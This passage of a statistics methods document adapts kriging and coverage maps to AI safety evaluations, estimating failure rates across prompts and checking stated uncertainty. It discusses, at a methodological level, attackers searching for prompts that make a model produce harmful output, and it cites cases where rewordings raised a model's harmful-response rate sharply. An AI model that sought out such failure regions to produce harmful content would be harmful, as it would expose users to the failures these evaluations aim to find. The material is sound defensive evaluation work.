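| The system has changed | Repeating old tests gives different results | No |

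### The variance ignores local results

Once the correlation model and the noise are fixed, the test results have no effect on the kriging variance. In 1989, Journel and Rossi wrote that the kriging variance only ranks arrangements of data and generally does not measure accuracy at a particular place. Goovaerts (1998), in *Pierre Goovaerts on Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, complained that people often misuse it as a measure of reliability. Goovaerts argued that it is informative about errors only under unusual conditions, and that otherwise it only shows where samples are few and more should be taken, which people can work out without geostatistics.

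Heuvelink and Pebesma examined the objection in a 2002 paper, and both defended the kriging variance in a 2006 mailing-list discussion. Pebesma considered it a perfectly good measure of uncertainty wherever a stationary model represents the data well, and pointed out that the variance, unlike a prediction interval, doesn't require a normal distribution. Heuvelink said their paper had concluded, among other things, that a measure of accuracy shouldn't necessarily depend strongly on local variation. Shibli (2006) replied that every technique has its uses and that people need to know which one suits their problem.

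A variance calculated from the spread of local results can be misleadingly low. Suppose every prompt in a region has a failure rate of 5%, and the evaluator has collected five responses to each of five neighboring prompts. There is a 28% chance that all 25 responses pass, in which case the variance would be zero even though the failure rate is still 5%.

Two studies compared the kriging variance with measures that depend on local data values. Rocha and Yamamoto (2000), in *Comparison Between Kriging Variance and Interpolation Variance as Uncertainty Measurements*, used nearly 7,000 drillholes from a Brazilian iron mine. They predicted the grade at each hole from its neighbors and calculated an "interpolation variance", the weighted average of the squared differences between the neighbors' grades and the prediction. The interpolation variance tracked the size of the errors reasonably well,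 while the kriging variance didn't track it at all.

Rocha and Yamamoto concluded that the interpolation variance was superior, but it gave false assurance more often than the kriging variance. Its 95% intervals contained the true iron grade only 61% of the time, compared with 82% for the kriging variance. Both figures may be low because the interval formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of samples, which is appropriate for an average but not for a single value.

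In *Designing optimal sampling configurations with ordinary and indicator kriging*, Lloyd and Atkinson (1999) predicted elevations in the English Lake District from regular grids of points. The ordinary kriging variance explained about 0.1% of the variation in the errors, while the variance from indicator kriging explained 72% to 80%. But the ordinary kriging variance takes only a few different values on a regular grid, so it could hardly have explained much.

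Indicator kriging also made larger errors than ordinary kriging, averaging 7.2 meters compared with 1.3 when points were 10 meters apart. In a smaller area, Lloyd and Atkinson adjusted the indicator method until its average error fell to 2.6 meters, and its variance then had almost no relation to its errors. The strong correlation between variance and error may therefore have come largely from places where the method predicted badly.

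The usual alternative is *conditional simulation*, which uses the correlation model to generate many complete sets of failure rates that all agree with the test results. Goovaerts suggested generating 100 and taking new samples where the simulated values vary most. Pebesma objected that if the simulations are Gaussian, their mean and variance at each point reproduce the kriging prediction and variance but take much more computation.

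Pebesma is right about single prompts under a Gaussian model. Simulation is more useful for quantities that depend on many prompts at once, such as the highest failure rate in a region. *Estimation of Space Deformation Model for Non-stationary Random Functions* (2014) recommends simulation for extremes and quantiles, which kriging doesn't predict well.

The evaluator can also let the variance differ between places. Goovaerts describes rescaling the variogram so that its sill matches the variance of the nearby data, which changes the kriging variance but not the prediction. *Nonparametric conditional risk mapping under heteroscedasticity* (2024) estimates how the mean and variance change across a map, then uses simulations to estimate the probability that the value at each place exceeds a threshold. When each prompt has a handful of responses, both methods need many prompts per region to avoid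 the false zeros in the example above.

For failure rates, the best remedy is usually a latent model of the log-odds, in which the uncertainty about a failure rate depends on how high the rate is. The model needs a good variance estimate, because the variance strongly affects the conversion from log-odds back to rates. Goovaerts gives the same warning about logarithms. If the predicted log-odds is −5, the expected failure rate is about 1.1% when the remaining variance is 1, but about 3.2% when it is 4.

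### The fitted variogram is treated as known

Standard kriging calculates the variance as if the fitted variogram were exact, which made the interval in Handcock's hillside example too narrow. Bayesian kriging gave a wider 95% interval, to which the fitted model assigned a probability of 99.99%.

Bayesian kriging averages over the covariance parameter values that are plausible given the data. Its variance is the average kriging variance across those values plus the variance of the predictions made with them.

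Suppose the data support range parameters of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 equally well. An untested prompt is 0.2 away from one exact test, the correlation is exponential, and the prior variance is 1.

| Result of the test | Variance if the range is taken as 2 | Bayesian variance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the mean | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 0.18 | 0.99 |

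An unusual result increases the Bayesian variance because the three models differ in how much of it they apply to the neighboring prompt. The evaluator is almost as uncertain after the most surprising result in the table as before the test.

A low kriging variance can be misleading if the estimated range parameter changes a lot when the evaluator resamples the prompts or leaves out a few of them. More tests reduce this problem, especially tests on pairs of prompts that are close together. Averaging over several covariance models helps only with uncertainty about which of those models is right. *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (2024) reports a test problem where none of the many variance and range values tried gave perfectly calibrated predictions.

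### The assumed smoothness is wrong

Two correlation models can agree at the distance between tests but disagree at shorter distances. Suppose two exact tests are one unit apart and their results have a correlation of 0.61. The exponential model exp(−d/2) and the squared-exponential (Gaussian) model exp(−d²/2) both give this correlation.

By symmetry, a prompt halfway between the tests has the same correlation r with each. The share of its variance that remains after both tests is

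1 − 2r² / (1 + 0.61).

The table also includes the Matérn model with ν = 3/2, which has intermediate smoothness.

| Model | Correlation at distance 1 | Correlation at distance 0.5 | Variance left at the midpoint | Standard deviation, if 10 points before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.61 | 0.78 | 24% | 4.9 points |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10% | 3.1 points |
| Squared-exponential | 0.61 | 0.88 | 3% | 1.7 points |

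If the true model is exponential, an evaluator who uses the squared-exponential model still makes nearly optimal predictions. Their expected squared error is 26% of the prior variance, compared with 24% under the true model, but the map gives 3%. Accurate-looking predictions therefore don't show that the stated variance is right.

An evaluator can make this mistake without meaning to choose a smooth model. Putting cosine distance into the exponential formula produces the squared-exponential model; this follows from the earlier formulas for distances on a sphere. Handcock warns that this model will rarely represent natural phenomena, and found that smoother fitted models generally gave less apparent uncertainty.

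The data may not show which smoothness is right. For Handcock's hillside, a model with a constant mean favored a Matérn smoothness between 0.5 and 1.5. When the mean could vary with position along the slope and distance to the nearest stream, the maximum likelihood estimate was 7.8, which describes an extremely smooth surface. The likelihood was so flat that Handcock advised against treating any single value as true.

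In theory, enough close, accurate measurements would identify a field's smoothness. *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) notes that Matérn fields with different smoothness are, in principle, perfectly distinguishable, and takes this as a sign that assuming the wrong smoothness can substantially harm predictions. *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* cites evidence that maximum likelihood usually gives good predictive distributions with a flexible Matérn model, but these distributions can be much too narrow or too wide if the model is wrong.

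To distinguish an exponential model from a squared-exponential one, the evaluator needs pairs of prompts closer together than the usual spacing. With a mean failure rate of 0.10, a field variance of 0.01 and no nugget, the exponential model predicts a variogram value of 0.0022 at half the spacing in the example, and the squared-exponential model predicts 0.0012. Sampling noise adds 0.008 to both values if each prompt gets ten responses, so distinguishing them takes about 700 independent pairs. With a hundred responses per prompt, about 50 pairs are enough, and the total number of responses is lower.

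Until such data exist, the exponential model is the safest default of the three. Fitting a Matérn model with unknown smoothness and averaging over the plausible smoothness values is safer still.

### Different topics vary differently

An AI model might refuse nearly every request about one topic but respond inconsistently to similar requests about another, as Larsen's results for self-harm and copyright suggest. A stationary kriging model still uses one variance and one range parameter for both topics.

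An invented example shows the effect. Half of the prompts concern a topic the model firmly refuses, and half concern a borderline topic. The evaluator knows each topic's mean but uses the average of the two topics' variances and a range parameter of 0.3. The untested prompt lies 0.1 from one exact test on the same topic.

| | Firmly refused topic | Borderline topic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 1% | 30% |
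| True standard deviation between prompts | 1 point | 20 points |
| True range parameter | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation on the map | 9.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Actual standard deviation of the error | 0.6 points | 19.9 points |

The map greatly overstates the uncertainty where the model is reliable and shows only half of it where the model is erratic. On the borderline topic, testing has barely reduced the error because the evaluator gives the test too much weight.

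Something similar happens in weather data. *Estimation of Spatial Deformation for Nonstationary Processes via Variogram Alignment* (2019) mapped annual precipitation with a stationary model, and the kriging standard deviations were nearly the same throughout the region. A second model, which stretched the map so that distances better matched differences in rainfall, gave a very different pattern of uncertainty. Its mean squared error was 16% lower than the stationary model's, and its mean absolute error was 10% lower.

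The evaluator can check for this problem by computing a separate variogram for each topic, after subtracting each topic's own sampling noise. In the example, five responses per prompt give an average noise variance of about 0.034 on the borderline topic and 0.002 on the firmly refused one. An evaluator who subtracted the same amount from both could mistake the difference in noise for a real difference between prompts.

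Fuentes and Patterson describe other reasons a stationary process can look nonstationary, including a badly modeled mean and a sampling method that favors certain places. Estimating the correlation in small neighborhoods gives noisy results, but large neighborhoods mix places that behave differently.

The simplest remedy is to give each topic its own variance and keep the same correlation curve for all of them. The prior variance C(0) in the kriging formula becomes the variance of the target's topic, as in *A Generalized Convolution Model and Estimation for Non-stationary Random Functions* (2014). With 50 unrelated prompts and exact failure rates, the standard error of a topic's estimated variance is about 20% of its value. Estimating a separate range parameter for a topic takes many more prompts, so it makes sense only for the most important topics.

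Lloyd and Atkinson also recommend dividing a varied area into more uniform parts. More tests fix this problem only if the statistical model allows the topics to differ. Otherwise, they give a more precise estimate of an average that fits neither topic.

### Behavior changes abruptly at a threshold

An AI model may comply with a request but refuse it once a certain detail is added. Repeated tests of reworded requests have found such jumps, and a smooth statistical model averages across them.

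Suppose prompts lie on a line and the failure rate switches at random points between 2% and 60%, with the two rates equally common. If the correlation between prompts one unit apart is again 0.61, the exponential model describes the means and covariances of these rates exactly. Halfway between two exact tests one unit apart, the kriging standard deviation is always 14 percentage points, but the typical size of the error depends on the two test results.

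| Results of the two tests | Prediction | True rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2% | 2.9% | 2%, about 98.5% of the time | 0.9 points |
| Both 2% | 2.9% | 60%, about 1.5% of the time | 57 points |
| One 2%, one 60% | 31% | 2% or 60%, equally often | 29 points |

The kriging variance is correct on average over the whole line but describes none of these cases well. The middle row is the dangerous one, because both tests look safe but the error is four standard deviations. A normal distribution would produce an error that large about once in 15,000 predictions, but here it happens about once in 66.

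Very different, well-measured failure rates at neighboring prompts suggest an abrupt change between them. The evaluator can locate this edge by testing intermediate prompts. Five responses per prompt are usually enough in this example, because a model that fails a prompt 60% of the time passes all five only 1% of the time. If realistic intermediate prompts exist, testing the midpoint each time narrows the location of a single edge to 1/32 of the original distance in five steps.

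Once the evaluator knows the cause of the jump, it is best to treat the two sides separately, as Burgess and Webster advised for soil boundaries. When the cause is unknown, indicator variograms for several thresholds can describe jumps better than one variogram for all values. If there are enough data, Shibli recommends them for fractured rock, where a single variogram may not show how the extreme values connect. Fuentes and Patterson suggest wavelets, which represent broad trends and sharp local changes in the same model. Both methods are hard to use with a few hundred pass-or-fail results in a high-dimensional space.

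More tests spread over the whole space would do little here, since most of them would land far from any edge.

### Failures sit in narrow regions

If failures are confined to a region that covers 0.1% of the target distribution, 1,000 random prompts have a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of missing it. It takes about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of landing at least one there.

Testing a prompt from the region may still not reveal the failure. If prompts in the region fail 20% of the time, each has a 33% chance of passing five times in a row. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure from the region, the evaluator needs about 4,500 prompts with five responses each, or about 15,000 with one response each. The second option uses about 7,000 fewer responses in total, so repeating prompts isn't the best way to search for unknown regions.

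A smooth model fitted to results from elsewhere can make a missed region look well covered. Suppose the region contains 0.1% of prompts, which fail half the time, and all other prompts fail 1% of the time. The true variance between prompts is 0.00024, a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the tests miss the region, every tested prompt has the same true failure rate. The estimated variance between prompts is then close to zero, which makes the kriging variance close to zero everywhere, including in the missed region.

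The overall failure rate would rise only from 1% to 1.05%, too little to notice in an ordinary evaluation. But at a million requests a day, the region would receive about 1,000 requests, and about 500 of them would fail.

Tests that miss a narrow failure region contain no direct sign of it. An isolated failure among prompts that pass suggests that such regions exist but doesn't show where the others are. Broadwater and Broadwater caution that a low predicted risk doesn't mean a prompt is safe, because many hidden failures lay outside the tenth of prompts they ranked riskiest.

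A search based on the same smooth model may have the same blind spot. Huang and colleagues use the Gaussian process to calculate the probability that a prompt's score exceeds a failure threshold. Where the model predicts a 1% failure rate with little uncertainty, that probability is almost zero for high thresholds, so the search is unlikely to test there.

The most useful remedy is to test suspected weak points deliberately, with a minimum number of prompts for each dangerous category, language and known type of attack. The evaluator should also keep some random tests, as Renganathan and Booth do, in case the list of suspected weak points is incomplete.

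Another option is to forecast rare failures without using distances between prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate the failure probability of each tested query and examine how the largest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They found this growth regular enough to forecast rare failures, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method forecasts how bad the worst queries will be but doesn't locate them. It could also fail if queries in an untested region fail for a reason that affects none of the tested queries.

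### Attackers search for failures

The kriging variance describes typical errors, but an attacker can try many prompts and keep the one that works best, so rare, large errors matter too.

Suppose the predicted log-odds of failure correspond to a 1% rate for every prompt in a region, and the errors are normal and independent. The worst true rate an attacker can find then depends on how many prompts they can try.

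| Number of prompts | Typical worst rate if the standard deviation is 1 | Typical worst rate if the standard deviation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 57% | 10% |

A region can have 75% coverage, which halves the standard deviation, and a predicted failure rate of 1%, and still contain a prompt that fails 10% of the time. For correlated errors, conditional simulation does the same calculation by recording the highest failure rate in each simulated set.

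These figures are probably optimistic, because they are based on an attacker who picks prompts from the evaluator's pool without learning from earlier attempts. Real attackers can improve a prompt that almost works, or write prompts that no ordinary user would send. The evaluator needs people or automated systems to attack the model, because more random tests don't solve this problem, and should report how much effort they spent and the worst failure they found.

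Adding the results of such attacks to the map creates another problem, because it mixes two kinds of sample. Suppose 500 random prompts have a failure rate of 2%, and 100 prompts from human attackers have a rate of 40%. The combined rate is 8.3%, which describes neither group. Statisticians call it *preferential sampling* when the choice of where to measure depends on the values expected there.

Preferential sampling, in which testers choose where to test based on the results they expect, can also distort the choice of further tests. Ferreira and Gamerman (2015), in *Optimal Design in Geostatistics under Preferential Sampling*, found in simulated data and spring rainfall data from Rio de Janeiro that the best locations for new measurements changed substantially once their model accounted for how the existing locations had been chosen.

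An evaluator should therefore fit the mean and the variogram to the random tests and report attack results separately. If there are too few random tests to fit them, the model has to account for how the attackers chose their prompts. *Correcting spatial Gaussian process parameter and prediction variance estimation under informative sampling* (2021) develops corrections for the covariance parameters and the kriging variance, but for surveys that select from a fixed set of locations. Attackers change their strategy as they learn.

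### The system changes after the tests

If the model, its settings, the system prompt or the judge changes, the map's variances stay as low as before, even though the failure rates may have changed.

The system prompt alone can greatly change how many prompts fail after passing at first. In Broadwater and Broadwater's tests of Qwen 2.5 7B on StrongREJECT, 309 prompts passed the first five times when the system prompt included a safety instruction, and only 2 failed in 20 further responses. Without the instruction, 277 prompts passed the first five times, and 21 failed later. An evaluator who tested the model with the instruction would have no warning of most of these failures if the operator later removed the instruction.

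Changing the judge can have a similar effect. Broadwater and Broadwater's automated judge missed 24% of the responses that a human counted as failures, so a stricter judge could reveal failures in regions that looked safe. This is the easiest change to handle, because the evaluator can rescore the saved responses without rerunning the model.

Changes to a model can be hard to notice when another company hosts it. Broadwater and Broadwater used a commercial service and had no permanent identifiers for the exact model versions or the hardware. They recommend new evaluations whenever the system or its use changes, and don't claim that their predictions apply to a different configuration.

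An evaluator can regularly repeat a fixed set of tests to detect a change. The most sensitive prompts are those on which the model already fails fairly often. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, noticing a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 independent responses before the change and 200 after it. A rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 before and 2,300 after. Repeating a fixed set can still miss a change that affects only prompts outside the set.

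After an update, the old tests may still contain some information. If the failure rates of the old and new versions have a correlation of κ, an exact test of the old version removes κ² of the variance at the same prompt. When κ is 0.8, the test removes 64% of the variance after one update. If each further update reduces the correlation by the same factor, the share falls to 41% after two and 26% after three. The evaluator has to estimate κ again for each update.

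## Checking the map before relying on it

An evaluator can check a coverage map by using it to predict test results it wasn't fitted to. The first checks below need only some results set aside beforehand, and the last need new responses or simulations. It's best to choose the pass marks before seeing any outcome, because a failed check is easy to excuse afterwards.

### Holding out prompts and whole topics

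The simplest check is to set aside a random fifth of the tested prompts, fit the map to the rest, and compare its predictions for the prompts set aside with their actual results. Doing this for each fifth in turn is called five-fold cross-validation.

Random hold-outs make the map look more accurate than it is for users' prompts when the tests contain groups of similar prompts. Suppose a held-out prompt is usually 0.05 from the nearest remaining test, while users' prompts are typically 0.5 from the nearest test. With an exponential correlation, a range parameter of 0.3, no nugget and a prior standard deviation of 10 percentage points, predicting from one exact test result gives a typical error of 5.3 points at a distance of 0.05 and 9.8 points at 0.5. The evaluator would therefore report about half the error that predictions for users' prompts would have.

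Random hold-outs also barely test the assumed mean. In simple kriging, the mean gets 15% of the weight at a distance of 0.05 and 81% at 0.5, so a badly wrong mean could go unnoticed.

Holding out whole topics avoids both problems. The evaluator removes every prompt on a topic, refits the map and predicts the missing results. Each time, the evaluator has to re-estimate the variogram, any trend and any learned transformation of the embeddings. Otherwise the held-out results influence the map used to predict them.

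Broadwater and Broadwater held out groups of prompts with the same intent. Their 5,694 prompts had 314 intent or category labels, about 18 prompts per label, so in a random split nearly every held-out prompt would have shared a label with some of the remaining prompts. They caution that even their grouped check doesn't show that predictions would carry over to new domains or real traffic. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies a stricter check to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It leaves out one dataset at a time, trains on the others and measures how far performance falls below the result from ordinary cross-validation.

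Hold-outs can also be too hard. Castruccio (2026), in *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next*, ran 25 methods on the original data of five contests. In one contest, the task was to predict ground temperatures that clouds had hidden from a satellite. Random hold-outs were too close to the remaining data, and large compact blocks were much too far from it. Hiding pixels under shifted copies of the real cloud pattern gave the best match. With these hold-outs, the ranking of methods in cross-validation agreed fairly well with their ranking on the hidden temperatures (correlation 0.73). With compact blocks, the correlation was −0.35, though this figure comes from an earlier set of runs that is not fully comparable.

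An evaluator can use this rule without any new test results. They measure the distance from each prompt in a pool of realistic prompts to its nearest test, then choose hold-outs whose distances to the remaining tests have a similar distribution. Judging topics that have no tests still requires holding out whole topics.

Even well-matched hold-outs can underestimate error. In the satellite contest, cross-validation errors were typically 21% smaller than errors on the hidden temperatures.

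### Whether the errors match the stated variance

A map can predict fairly well and still give the wrong variance. Goovaerts describes a direct check that divides each squared prediction error by the kriging variance and averages the results. The average should be close to 1. A value of 4 means typical errors are twice as large as the kriging variance implies.

For failure rates, the denominator must include the noise in the held-out result:

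(observed rate − predicted rate)² / (kriging variance + noise variance).

In the earlier two-prompt example, the kriging variance was 0.0079 and the noise variance of ten fresh responses was 0.0090, so the expected squared error was their sum, 0.0169. Dividing the squared error by the kriging variance alone would give an average ratio of 2.1 (0.0169 / 0.0079), even for a good map. The noise variance should be calculated from the predicted failure rate, because the observed rate would give zero noise for a held-out prompt with no failures.

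If the judge errs independently on each response, the noise term already covers those errors, because the failure rate is defined by that judge's verdicts. But if the judge makes the same mistake on every response to a prompt, collecting more responses won't average it out, and a check with the same judge can't detect it. The evaluator should have people score a random sample of the held-out responses to estimate how much the judge's errors vary between prompts. If the map is meant to predict human verdicts, the evaluator should correct any consistent bias, then add that variance to the denominator.

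The ratio is unstable when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% everywhere, the map predicts it exactly, and each held-out prompt gets five responses. About 95% of prompts have no failures, which gives a ratio of 0.05. A prompt with one failure has a ratio of 18. The expected average is 1, but with 100 held-out prompts its standard error is 0.46, so a result of 1.5 could easily occur by chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 2,100 prompts.

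The overall average can also look good when variances are too high in one topic and too low in another, because the errors cancel. The evaluator should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each major topic and for prompts at different distances from the nearest test. A ratio that rises with distance suggests that the map understates uncertainty where tests are sparse.

The intervals need a separate check because the ratio doesn't measure the shape of the distribution. About 90% of held-out results should fall inside their 90% intervals, which must again allow for noise. When failures are rare, this check is far too easy to pass. Gemma 3n E4B passed all five times on 5,610 of 5,694 prompts, so a map that predicted no failures anywhere would have been right on 98.5% of them. A stricter check would use only prompts with a high predicted failure rate, or collect many more responses to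 a random subset.

### How kriging's intervals did in the contests

Castruccio provides a broad test of kriging's stated uncertainty, although it uses rainfall, radiation, temperature and simulated fields rather than prompts. The re-analysis covers 29 leaderboards, 25 of them for simulated data. On 27 of the 29, the hidden points lay among the measured ones, and the 90% intervals for kriging and most other families of methods contained a median of 90% to 93% of the hidden values.

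The satellite temperatures were harder to predict because the clouds left large gaps. Every family's 90% intervals contained fewer than 90% of the hidden values. Kriging and Gaussian processes came closest, partly because their intervals were wide enough to compensate for a consistent error. All the methods underestimated temperatures in one hot northern gap. The original contest had similar problems, and nine of its twelve entries produced 95% intervals that contained only 36% to 93% of the hidden temperatures.

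The gaps alone do not explain the failure. When a simulated dataset had the same gaps but its values came from a stationary Gaussian field, as kriging assumes, the intervals from kriging and Gaussian processes were not too narrow. Kriging's uncertainty far from the data was therefore reliable when its assumptions held and too small when they didn't.

Several methods predicted about equally well near a measurement, where the choice of assumptions hardly mattered, but they diverged far from the data. Pixels more than seven grid cells inside a gap made up about a fifth of the hidden pixels but accounted for roughly two-fifths of the total squared error. This is a good reason to report a map's errors by distance from the data, since a sparse safety evaluation consists largely of gaps.

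### Comparing the map with plain rivals

Kriging is worth its complexity only if it predicts better than simple methods. Comparing it with two of them is enough for most purposes. One predicts the topic's average failure rate for every prompt in that topic, and the other averages the results of, say, the 20 nearest tested prompts. If kriging doesn't predict better than the topic averages, distances within a topic add nothing useful, and a table of failure rates by topic would be clearer.

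Broadwater and Broadwater made a similar comparison for finding hidden failures, though without kriging. Each figure is the number of hidden failures in the top tenth of a ranking, relative to random choice.

| Ranking method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Similarity to the five most similar failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
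| Logistic regression on embeddings and text features | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Boosted decision trees on the same inputs | 2.54 | 1.87 |

Logistic regression did worse than looking at neighbors, and the decision trees did only slightly better. The 95% interval for the trees on Gemma was 1.34 to 2.36, which includes all the other Gemma figures, so these results don't show which method is best.

Comparing the methods' predictions on the same held-out prompts shows differences between them more clearly, because an unusually difficult prompt then affects every method. Castruccio often found differences this way that were too small to detect by comparing against earlier contestants' published scores.

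When failures are rare, squared error gives a good score to a method that predicts almost none. A better score here is the logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the observed number of failures. It heavily penalizes a method that gives failures almost no probability if one then occurs.

### Probing paraphrases in covered regions

Held-out prompts from an existing test set may not show how much wording matters. The evaluator should therefore choose some prompts at random from regions that count as covered, write several new wordings of each, and collect about 20 responses to each wording.

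Suppose the prior standard deviation is 10 points and the map gives the new wordings a coverage of 75%, which implies a standard deviation of 5 points. At a mean failure rate of 10%, sampling noise adds a variance of about 0.004. If the typical error is really 10 points, the ratio of squared error to stated variance will average (0.010 + 0.004) / (0.0025 + 0.004), or about 2.2. That would mean the nugget is too small and the covered area should shrink.

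Rewording a request can greatly change how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the tested models. Qwen 2.5 7B failed 0.02% of the time on the original wording of one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and 45% of the time on the most harmful rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the effect of a typical one, but a map that treated the original as good evidence about all its rewordings would have missed a serious failure.

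### Planting a known failure

Narrow failure regions are the hardest to check for because held-out tests can miss them, just as the original tests did. The evaluator can instead create such a region and see what happens to the map.

Simulating this means choosing a small group of similar prompts from the pool, setting their failure rate to 50%, generating artificial results for all the tested prompts and rerunning the whole analysis. Doing this a few hundred times with groups of different sizes and positions shows how often the map would give warning. A more realistic and expensive check is to train a copy of the model to fail on one narrow type of request, then have a colleague who doesn't know the type run the evaluation.

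With 500 randomly chosen prompts and five responses to each, the chance of at least one failure in the planted region is as follows.

| Region's share of prompts | Chance of seeing a failure there |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38% |
| 0.3% | 77% |
| 1% | 99% |

When the tests miss the region, the map should at least show it as uncovered. The evaluator should count cases of false assurance, in which the map shows high coverage of the region and predicts a failure rate below the acceptable limit. If these are common for regions of 0.3%, the evaluator shouldn't use the map to rule out failures of that size. The simulation can also show whether the rule for choosing further tests would eventually find the region.

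The planted region needs its own score, because the average error over all prompts can be low even when the predictions miss that region completely. One of the contests that Castruccio re-entered included a simulated radiation emergency. Only two of the 200 measured stations showed the release, and seven of the 808 hidden stations lay inside it. A general-purpose model called TabPFN never predicted more than about a fifth of the radiation measured at those seven stations, yet its average error would have placed it second. When Castruccio tuned ordinary kriging by cross-validation, the selected version predicted the same value everywhere.

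### The area of applicability

The errors measured on held-out prompts apply only to prompts that are about as similar to the tests as the held-out ones were. In *Predicting into unknown space*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) use this idea to define an *area of applicability*, where the error should on average match the cross-validation error. Their method has four steps.

1. Multiply each coordinate by its importance in the prediction model, so that irrelevant differences count for little.
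2. Measure the distance from a new point to the nearest training point, and divide it by the average distance between training points. The result is the *dissimilarity index*.
3. Calculate the same index for every training point, using its nearest neighbor from a different cross-validation fold.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold. New points above it are outside the area.

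Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, with 25 to 100 sample points each and a random forest as the prediction model. Inside the area, the average difference between the true error and the cross-validation error was close to zero. Outside it, the true errors were considerably larger.

Later software changed some details. *waywiser* (2023) gives the threshold in the published version of the method as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts the training points within the threshold distance, because one nearby point is weaker support than many.

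For prompts, the result depends strongly on the folds. Suppose the average distance between tests is 1.2 and a user's prompt is 0.6 from the nearest one, so its index is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Random folds might give a threshold of 0.3, which puts the prompt outside the area, while whole-topic folds might give 0.7, which puts it inside. Both results can be correct, because the prompt can be too unusual for the small error from random hold-outs to apply, but not for the larger error from topic hold-outs.

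The area of applicability complements kriging variance because it doesn't depend on a fitted sill or range parameter. But it still assumes that distances between prompts reflect differences in the model's behavior. It doesn't show that errors inside the area are small, and it can't detect a narrow failure between tested prompts. In a high-dimensional embedding where nearly all distances are similar, the dissimilarity index will be close to 1 almost everywhere and hardly separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones.

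### Methods that do not need smoothness across prompts

If the map fails these checks, the evaluator can still answer some of the same questions without assuming that similar prompts have similar failure rates.

**Random sampling** is the most direct way to estimate the overall failure rate. If a model answers once to each of 3,000 prompts drawn at random from the target distribution and never fails, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If it fails three times, the exact two-sided 95% interval is 0.02% to 0.29%. This method does not show where the failures are.

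*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same exact Clopper-Pearson interval to repeated responses to a single prompt. When no response fails, the interval's lower limit is zero, however many responses the evaluator has collected. The paper therefore adds a way to prove that a prompt's failure rate is at least a certain size. A program explores possible responses token by token, favoring those that seem likely to turn harmful, and adds up the model's probabilities for the harmful ones it finds. The total can't exceed the true rate, because it leaves out any harmful responses that the program missed. For the same reason, a low total doesn't show that a prompt is safe. The proof assumes that a response stays harmful once part of it is harmful.

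**Conformal bounds** predict how many responses a prompt can get before the first unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to make this prediction, then uses separate prompts to adjust it. The method aims for a bound that, for at least 90% of new prompts, is no later than the first unsafe response. This guarantee allows a small statistical tolerance. It holds even if repeated responses to the same prompt depend on one another, and even if the prediction model is poor, though the bounds are then less useful.

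Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts, each the beginning of a sentence, with about 30 million responses from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The share of prompts that met their bound stayed close to 90%. An automatic classifier labeled responses as toxic or not, so its errors affect the bounds.

The guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones, and it holds on average over all prompts. It may not hold for a single topic, or for prompts chosen because their bounds look reassuring, so the method can't give an evaluator assurance about a particular region.

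**Tail-risk estimation** measures very small failure rates on single prompts. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each request once. With 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

Collecting that many responses takes a lot of compute, so the method samples from a version of the model altered to be less safe. It then corrects for this by weighting each harmful response. If a response is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If 100 of 500 responses are harmful and all 100 have this weight, the estimated failure rate is 0.2/2,000, or 0.01%. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

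The method requires both access to the model's weights and an altered version of the model that readily produces the same kinds of harm as the original. If the altered version rarely produces one kind, a small sample will probably miss that kind and give too low an estimate.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst failure rate among new prompts. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to the evaluation and made forecasts for the rest. Since each original request had 25 rewordings, nearly every one had rewordings in both parts. The forecasts were accurate, but they show less about requests on new topics than they would have if all rewordings of a request had been kept in the same part.

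| Method | What it can establish | What it assumes instead of smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling with an exact bound | The average failure rate over the target distribution | Independent draws from that distribution |
| Partial search of possible responses | A minimum failure rate for one prompt | Access to token probabilities, and harm that later text can't undo |
| Conformal bound | How soon failures occur, averaged over prompts | New prompts from the same distribution as the calibration prompts |
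| Tail-risk estimation | A very small failure rate for one prompt | Access to the weights, and an altered model with similar failures |

All four methods also depend on the judge. They can complement a map, since random sampling can check its overall average and tail-risk estimation can check individual prompts with high coverage.

### Which decisions a checked map can support

The standard of proof for a map should depend on the decision it informs. Using a poor map to choose the next tests wastes some of the budget, but using one to approve a release could expose many people to failures. Broadwater and Broadwater similarly recommend their own rankings for deciding where to collect evidence, not for certifying safety. They describe maps of reliability across whole domains as a future application that still needs validation on real use.

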